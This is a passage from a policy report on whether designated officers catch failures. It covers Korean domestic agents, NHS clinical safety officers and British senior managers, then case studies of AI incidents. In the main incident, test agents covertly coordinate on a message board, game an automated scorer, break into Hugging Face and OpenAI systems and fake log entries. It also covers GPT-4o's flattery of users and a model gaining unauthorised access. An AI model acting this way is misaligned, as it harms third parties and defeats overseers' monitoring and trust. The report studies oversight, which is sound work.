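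### Domestic agents in South Korea

South Korea has had more trouble with local representatives than most countries, and its officials have examined them more closely. Since 2018, it has required large foreign online services with no office in the country to appoint a domestic agent to deal with users and the authorities.

In 2021 a member of parliament, Kim Young-sik, obtained official data on these agents. Kang's *Youngsik Kim Proposes 'Google Proxy Law'* reports that the agents of nine companies, including Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, all used the same address. The agents were companies of a similar type, founded around the same time, and each listed its purpose as acting as a domestic agent. Kim complained that such a company could slip away "like a loach" after breaking the law.

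Kim was promoting a bill, and a shared address does not prove that an agent does its job badly, since a specialist firm can represent many clients well, as law firms do. But a company set up only to represent others is unlikely to employ anyone who knows how Google's or Facebook's systems work, so it can only answer technical questions with what its client tells it.

Parliament first tightened the rules for telecommunications and online services. Under a June 2022 amendment, reproduced in CYRILLA's *Telecommunications Business Act*, a foreign company that has a Korean subsidiary must choose it as the agent. But in October 2023 another legislator, Park Wan-joo, said that the science ministry's only way to contact Meta's agent was an automated line that sent callers to Facebook's website. Moon (2023), in *Meta fails to provide communication channel in Korea*, also reports that Facebook Korea,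 which had supplied the number, said its role was limited to advertising and sales.

Privacy law followed later. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Strengthening the Overseas Business Operator Representative System*, a sponsor of the 2025 reform argued that the old rules regulated little about an agent except its location, so companies could appoint one only as a formality. Since 2 October 2025, a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary has had to appoint that subsidiary as its privacy agent and supervise its work, or risk a fine. MLex (2025) reported that the draft decree applied this rule to any Korean company in which the foreign firm held at least 30% of the shares or appointed more than half of the executives. The draft would also require the foreign firm to set compliance plans, check that the agent carried them out and provide training every year.

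Shortly before the new rule took effect, the privacy regulator checked who the agents were. It found that 16 foreign companies were using law firms or other separate entities rather than their Korean subsidiaries. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Google, Meta, OpenAI, etc. Required to Designate Korean Subsidiaries as Domestic Representatives*. The regulator told all 16 to change their agents. AliExpress, Temu, Airbnb, BYD and Oracle had already appointed their subsidiaries.

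This is stronger evidence than the legislators' complaints because it comes from an official inspection. It does not show that the 16 companies were breaking the privacy law, because the new requirement had not yet taken effect. The regulator also seems to have checked only who the agents were, not what they knew or how quickly they could get an answer from headquarters.

A subsidiary is easier to find than a shell company and has more to lose. Its staff can also look up colleagues in the company directory. But if Facebook Korea described itself accurately, a subsidiary may be a sales office with no more access to the systems than a law firm has. The duty to train the agent should help, although headquarters would decide what the training covers.

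The first appointments under South Korea's AI Basic Act show a different compromise. Digital Today reported in 2026 that Anthropic was the only overseas AI company to have notified the ministry of a representative. Anthropic named its Korean company, Anthropic Korea, and made a legal executive at its headquarters the person responsible. This executive can presumably get answers from Anthropic's engineers much more easily than a lawyer in Seoul could, but Korean officials may find it harder to summon someone abroad. A ministry official said OpenAI was also subject to the requirement, and that companies were still working out how much authority a representative should have.

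No European regulator appears to have published a comparable inspection of representatives under the GDPR or the AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models are only a few months old, so it has had little time to find out how providers' representatives perform. A regulator could start cheaply by copying Soltes's test of company hotlines. An official would send each representative the same technical question, such as which dangerous capabilities the provider had tested for, and record how long it took to get a useful answer.

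### Clinical safety officers in England

The best evidence on whether organisations do the required checks comes from England's National Health Service. Two legally binding standards apply to its digital tools. The manufacturer must assess the clinical risks of its product, and each NHS organisation must then assess the risks of using it locally. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must have a clinical safety officer throughout a product's development. A clinician trained as a clinical safety officer must carry out both assessments.

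For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, asking how many digital tools they used and how many had these assessments. Of the 204 that replied, 178 could say how many tools they had, for a total of 14,747. This total counts a product once for each organisation that uses it, because each has to do its own assessment. Among tools with usable data, 17% had both assessments, 13% had one and 70% had neither.

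The widely reported figure of more than 10,000 unassessed tools is an extrapolation. Oskrochi and colleagues counted 5,982 unassessed tools among the 8,536 with complete data and assumed a similar proportion among the rest. The real number could easily be higher, since organisations that cannot say which tools they have assessed probably keep poor records of their tools in general. Some hospital trusts also reported as few as three tools in total, which is implausibly low for a modern hospital.

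For most of these tools, there is no sign that anyone asked for an assessment, so a clinical safety officer apparently never had the chance to look for faults. Better training for officers would not have fixed this. The organisations' explanations were mostly about routine administration. One did not request the manufacturer's assessment when buying a product, saying suppliers "should provide this by default". Another reviewed older systems only after a serious incident or when someone was developing them further. A third had begun its safety process only in 2022 and applied it just to new systems and upgrades.

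Even when officers do get involved, their training is a concern. They typically receive 9 to 12 hours before they qualify, much of it through online modules. The expert whom a medical device maker's EU representative must have on call needs far more preparation. In the experience of Oskrochi and colleagues, good clinical safety officers understand the technology, know how clinical work is done and have the confidence to challenge senior people, sometimes in the middle of a purchase. Such short training cannot provide much of that, though officers bring clinical knowledge from their main profession.

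Two of the researchers sell clinical safety services and would benefit if hospitals did more of this work. However, their figures come from NHS organisations' own answers, and those organisations had an incentive to make themselves look good. The law required them to respond, so the sample is better than that of most surveys, but 35 did not reply. A further 36 at first claimed exemptions, and 13 of those answered when challenged. Digital Health, which covers NHS technology, reported in *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* that the chair of its council of clinical safety officers found the results "alarming" but not surprising.

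A tool without an assessment may still be safe. The standards cover ordinary software as well as AI, including some software used for clerical work. The council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for years. An error in one version of QRISK2, a calculator that doctors use to estimate the risk of heart disease, went unnoticed from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest starting assessments with the tools that most directly influence treatment.

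An assessment also does not guarantee safety. The researchers did not check the quality of the documents, and they know of some that were barely altered templates or copies of another hospital's work. The 17% is therefore probably an upper limit on the share of tools that were properly assessed on both sides.

Full compliance is possible, at least on a modest scale. Thirteen organisations had both assessments for every tool, including one with 50 tools. More than half of the organisations that replied had 50 or fewer. Oskrochi and colleagues recommend outside enforcement, a central database of manufacturers' assessments and a way for hospitals to share their own. Sharing would particularly help officers with little technical training, who could see what colleagues elsewhere had found in the same product.

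### Senior managers in British finance

British financial regulators have gone further than most in making a named person responsible for each area of a company's work. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who is in charge of what. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime has no separate post for AI, and responsibility for it usually falls to whoever runs operations and technology.

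A map like this would show which individual is accountable for each risk, which OpenAI's public framework leaves open. It would not show that person what the models were doing, but a manager who knows they will be judged on whether they took "reasonable steps" has a strong reason to ask for information and record the request.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, published an evaluation of it in December 2020. Most of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator and, like the Australian bank executives, judging their own conduct.

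Fines on individual managers have been rare. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and in 2023 they fined TSB's former chief information officer over a failed computer migration. This could mean that managers have become more careful, or that it is hard to prove a manager did too little. The Staley case is a warning for AI companies because the bank's most senior executive interfered with a channel meant to bring problems to light.

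In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime, and the government aims to halve the burden on firms. Much of that burden is paperwork about appointments, which could probably be reduced without weakening a manager's responsibility for an area of work.

### Chief AI officers and AI governance staff

There is much less evidence about people whose main job is to oversee AI. In March 2024 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and the Trump administration kept the post when it rewrote the rules in April 2025. Many agencies gave the title to an existing chief information, data or technology officer. These officers know where their agency keeps its logs and whom to ask about them, but they may have to judge systems that their own departments chose.

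These officers also depend on other people's lists of AI systems. In December 2023, before the posts became compulsory, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps or errors in most of the inventories it examined. An officer cannot oversee a system that is not on the list. Hospitals without a register of their software have much the same problem.

Much of the survey work on the private sector comes from organisations with a commercial interest in AI governance. *AI Governance Profession Report*, by Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, describes how far organisations have set up AI governance programmes and how they run them. It was published by the IAPP, an association that trains and certifies privacy and AI governance professionals, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Both gain if companies believe they need more AI governance.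 Even an accurate count of programmes would be weak evidence that the staff running them find faults.

Some organisations are likely to give the job to the data protection officers they already have. In the survey by Gaullier and colleagues, 72% of these officers thought their profession should oversee how organisations apply new EU laws such as the AI Act. About a quarter were fully involved in that work, 47% were partly involved and 28% were not involved. Data protection officers already know how to question a business about its systems, and the GDPR protects them from dismissal for doing their existing job. But many are short of time and technical knowledge, and adding AI to their duties without adding staff would make both problems worse.

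## Case reports of failures missed and caught

Unlike surveys of how well informed officers feel, a case report can follow one warning from the person who saw it to the person who should have acted on it. The fullest such account from any AI developer is OpenAI's report on its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Accounts of other failures at OpenAI, Meta and xAI are much shorter and rarely identify who made the decisions.

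### From the first message to the public admission

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each copy of a model worked as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself, and should have had no contact with the others. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents nonetheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could cheat.

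The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
| About 26 May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team | Not disclosed |
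| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged network scanning | On-call responders, who found the message board | Advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents brought down an internal server | Responders and the leaders of incident response | Repaired the server and restarted testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | Staff who heard the news | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was safe |
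| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged odd use of internal credentials | Responders | Began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Responders and then senior executives | Told Hugging Face, blocked the test and went public |

The team that saw the message board in May had the earliest chance to prevent the attack, about six and a half weeks before it began. OpenAI has not disclosed which team this was, whether it told anyone or whether it thought the behaviour mattered. On the same day, agents doing unrelated work used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

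The responders on 27 June understood more, because they found the message board and traced the scanning to a hacking test. They may have felt this explained the alert, since a hacking test is expected to produce hacking. OpenAI does not mention anyone more senior taking part in the decision to let the test continue.

Senior people were definitely involved by 5 July. But the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board, which on-call staff had identified eight days earlier. WIRED quotes a post by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer: "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". WIRED asked why staff who knew about the board had not told him and other executives. A spokesperson repeated only that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

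The second of the four steps in catching a failure therefore broke down in both May and June, because a sign existed but did not reach the people in charge. In July a different sign reached them, but they misread it as only a damaged server. They repaired the server competently but missed that the episode was also evidence of what the models would do to finish a task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that rebuilding the server cleared the message board as a side effect. The agents had built a new one by 8 July.

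Stuckey runs security at one of the world's leading AI companies, so a lack of technical skill probably does not explain what he missed. He could not interpret the messages because he had never heard of them. The leaders might also have needed an alignment specialist to see why agents cooperating without permission was more worrying than a broken server.

The published accounts do not establish whether anyone told a safety lead or a committee before 20 July. Dylan Scandinaro was Head of Preparedness throughout these weeks, but OpenAI's report does not mention him. The board's Safety and Security Committee first appears in the accounts on 24 July, when a spokesperson said it was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group and the committee later reviewed the repairs and the investigation. They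 may have heard something earlier, in which case OpenAI would have had to explain why they did not act.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI's staff had few signs of the attack while it was happening. The company had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an employee who said that models being evaluated ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. This seems backwards, because these models also had fewer safeguards than the versions OpenAI sells.

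OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitoring after seeing the behaviour it was trying to detect, so the monitors may do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour.

The alert on 19 July was about a separate break-in. After attacking Hugging Face, agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. Responders noticed and began stopping the tests the same day, so they caught this failure, though late. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents could by then read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such access might eventually have been able to interfere with the alarms.

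At first, nobody connected this activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted the company, which had already cancelled two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI's alarms might never have uncovered the attack, and Hugging Face would probably have had to trace it to OpenAI from the outside.

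### A warning that reached the executives

At least one warning reached OpenAI's senior executives. Months before the attack, two employees emailed them because they thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures.

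The recipients of the emails are not public. But according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, staff say that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, make many of the everyday decisions about security, and that Sam Altman is not deeply involved. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting concerns.

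The two employees identified the weakness that later prevented OpenAI from seeing an attack on another company, though they did not predict such an attack and were not warning about the message board. If their account is right, the warning passed the first two steps and probably the third, since "we are not watching these models" is easy to understand. It failed at the last step because of a release date, so more technical training for the executives would hardly have helped.

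*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the company should replace its management and that the board should be liable if it does nothing. By Thompson's standard, executives who had received such emails could not easily plead ignorance of the risk. But executives at a fast-growing company presumably receive many warnings, and the ones that come true are much easier to recognise afterwards. An outsider would need to see the other warnings from those months, and what the executives did about them, to judge how careless the reply was.

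### What the outside investigators could not see

Almost everything known about who received which warning comes from OpenAI or from journalists. The METR and Redwood Research investigators' remit covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's handling of the incident. METR says the agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which is longer than Fortune reported but still excludes the sighting in May and the later break-in at OpenAI. Nearly all the records METR reviewed date from 7 July or later.

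The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and could request data, but they could not experiment on the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received a broader set of 1,196. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, said this greatly changed their understanding of what had happened, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). A responsibility officer who works only from records that colleagues have selected could be misled in the same way, even if those colleagues are honest.

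Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One did not make clear that an attacker had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. The investigators caught some of these mistakes, but could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied to them. Over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had faked, though METR found only small and obvious examples.

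OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where it notes otherwise. It also admits that it worried harsh treatment would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction. Jackson and Ford object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The Gujarat experiment suggests that such arrangements can badly distort an audit. However, METR took no fee from OpenAI, so it lacked one of the incentives that made the factories' auditors lenient.

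State officials may find out more about who knew what. Attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Alabama's sent the company a subpoena in August. Unlike METR, they can compel people to answer, but they will probably need help understanding what they receive.

### New rules for raising the alarm

OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how early warnings were escalated contributed to the incident. It writes in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the technical report published the same day uses "could" instead of "should". The company has promised clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. The possible triggers for escalation include unauthorised coordination between agents, so a team that saw a message board today would have a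 definite reason to report it.

The biggest change is that OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when responders apparently needed a reason to stop the test. The new rule helps most when nobody understands what is happening, which is when an accountable person is least able to contribute.

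The rule might still have failed in June, because the responders had an explanation for the scanning. Staff who thought a hacking test was behaving normally could have declared the alert false well within half an hour. The rule also applies only to the most severe alerts, so its success depends on how OpenAI ranks them. In August the company was still developing its list of triggers and its tools for halting tests across the organisation. The published plan assigns responsibilities to teams but does not identify an executive who would answer for a bad decision.

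Reporting rules also depend on staff who are willing to speak. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's main technical contact. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI denies this and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once. In an internal memo quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a research leader says the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

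OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The dismissals could discourage warnings whoever is right. The three wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak, and engineers who don't know exactly which conversations are allowed may have fewer of them.

### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Their warning reached the people deciding on the launch, who overruled it. In a review published that May, OpenAI explained that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version.

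OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and the testers had mostly noticed a change in tone. The decision makers therefore had to weigh the testers' vague unease against favourable numbers, and they relied on the numbers. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after widespread complaints. It called the launch the wrong decision but did not say who had made it.

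An officer who relies on evidence will handle this kind of problem badly, because the testers could not yet prove anything. A more expert officer might have asked them what bothered them and then designed a quick test for it. But expertise could also have made an officer trust the numbers more. OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement. That gives testers more influence, though someone must still decide which doubts are serious enough to block a launch.

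### Meta's approved rules and Grok's unapproved instructions

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages, permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. The people who might have caught the problem, including Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist, had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

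A person can object to such a rule without understanding how a language model works. The reviewers may have skimmed a long document, or each may have assumed that another department was checking that part. Some may have read the passage and accepted it. Reuters' report does not show which happened. The difference matters because a shorter document would help with careless reading but not with bad judgement. The case is a clear example of Thompson's problem of many hands, since several approvals gave the company little protection and left no obvious person to blame.

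xAI had the opposite problem with its chatbot Grok, because the company said that nobody with authority had approved the changes. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and pointed out that this person had come from OpenAI. Three months later Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI explained that someone had modified its instructions at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, and had got around the company's review process.

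If these explanations are true, xAI let individual employees change the behavior of a chatbot used by millions of people without any manager knowing. Users found both changes, and outsiders cannot check the company's account of who made them. Babuschkin's version also resembles the pattern Elish describes, in which a junior person with limited control of the system gets the blame. The employee made the change, but someone more senior had allowed a process that let one person make it alone.

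After the incident in May, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Publishing the instructions was a good idea because it lets thousands of outsiders look for problems. In July, however, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed an update to the surrounding code and said the update had been active for 16 hours. Either the monitoring team did not yet exist, it missed something that X users could see, or it could not get anyone to act quickly enough.

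### TSB and its supplier

Many organisations will have to judge an AI system that another company runs. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the British bank TSB, was in a similar position in April 2018, when the bank moved the records of about five million customers to a new computer platform. Sabis, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, built and ran the platform with dozens of subcontractors. Customers lost access to their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December.

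Abarca understood computer systems and had a contract that let him ask questions. But Sabis controlled the platform, and Abarca relied too heavily on its assurances that it and its subcontractors were ready. Some of the subcontractors' statements described work they expected to finish, not work they had already tested. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 under the Senior Managers Regime for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. Regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

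The regulator expected Abarca to notice that the assurances were not evidence and to ask for more, not to find the platform's faults himself. That standard is also realistic for an AI officer at a hospital or bank, because distinguishing "we have tested this" from "we expect this to work" takes some experience but no access to the model. It is harder to meet when the supplier is a large AI developer that can refuse to answer. Abarca did not get what he needed even though TSB and Sabis belonged to the same group.

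The fine came five years after the failure, when he had already left the bank. It may have made other managers more careful, but it did not help TSB's customers.

### Two decisions to be cautious

Companies have also acted on warning signs in time. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against theft of the model and against its use to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon had scored about two and a half times as well with the model's help as with the internet alone. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require the safeguards, but it concluded that it could no longer clearly rule this out.

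The policy at the time gave the final decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan. The warning passed all four steps. Staff had a test for a danger that the policy already described, they reported the results to two named people who could interpret them, and those people acted before the launch. The rule also helped, because Anthropic needed to show only that it could not rule out the danger. OpenAI's 30-minute limit is based on a similar default.

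Amodei and Kaplan did not have to give up much, however. The model came out on the day the safeguards took effect, so the decision does not show what either man would do if caution meant cancelling a launch. Later, the filters for biological weapons were off for Anthropic's contractors. An officer who makes the right decision may still not know whether colleagues have carried it out everywhere.

In early August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached what it called a critical threshold, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models at that level even during development. The company later said more cautiously that its Astra models "may have" critical capabilities. It paused some training of its latest models, moved staff to security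 and alignment work, and at the end of August was still holding back its largest planned training run of this type.

In this case, nobody outside the company knows who made the decision. The framework assigns such decisions to OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI told TNW that its specialists in dangerous capabilities report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, but it has not disclosed whether she recommended the slowdown. The timing suggests that the company's normal procedures don't deserve all the credit. The Hugging Face attack had become public two weeks earlier, and legislators were demanding answers. Executives had recently told worried employees that tests must go ahead on schedule, but now they were willing to accept a delay. Public pressure may have influenced them more than the test result did.

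Both warnings came from tests for a danger that the company had defined in advance. There was no test or threshold for the message board or for GPT-4o's flattery. Two catches are too few to prove a rule, but they fit the argument that demanding evidence works best against known dangers.

### Which cases become public

Anthropic and OpenAI announced these two decisions partly because they affected products and partly because caution makes a company look responsible. The companies have less reason to announce that an officer sent back a weak assessment or asked for another week of testing, so the public record may make officers look worse than they are. Failures also attract journalists, investigators and lawyers who look for overlooked warnings, while few people search the records of a successful launch for warnings that someone handled correctly.

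Hindsight also exaggerates failure. The alert of 27 June looks decisive now, but OpenAI's responders may have seen many similar alerts that month that came to nothing. If one alert in a thousand leads to serious harm, staff who let a test continue will usually be right, and reports will cover only the cases where they were wrong. OpenAI has not published how many alerts its staff received, so nobody can say whether their decision was careless or unlucky.

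Other faults never become public, which makes officers look better than they are. Booth reports that California's and New York's laws require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose its role in the attack. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

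Several other developers came forward only after OpenAI had. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, and the Chinese company Moonshot had a similar episode. OpenAI has since been going through old records and notifying the organisations its agents affected. Companies evidently find more failures when they have a strong reason to look for them, as they did in the summer of 2026.

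Chance also affects whether failures are caught. Booth describes a model that gained unauthorised access during internal use at Anthropic. The company found out when the model emailed an Anthropic researcher who was having lunch in a park. Without the email, the access might have gone unnoticed.

The two kinds of bias can produce the same public record at companies with very different catch rates. Suppose one company's officers catch 30 of 45 serious faults and miss 15. All the misses become public, but the company announces only five of the catches. A second company's officers catch five of 100 serious faults and miss 95. That company announces all five catches, and outsiders discover 15 of the misses. Anyone who counts published cases will find five catches and 15 misses at each company, a catch rate of 25%, although the true rates are 67% at the first and 5% at the second.

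Aviation has partly remedied this with a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. American pilots, air traffic controllers and others can use it to report mistakes and near misses, even harmless ones. Regulators offer people who report promptly some protection from penalties. A similar system for AI developers would collect cases like the sighting in May and the alert in June before anyone knew how they would end. It would still miss faults that no employee had noticed, and a pilot can recognise a near miss more easily than an engineer can recognise a new kind of misbehaviour in a log.
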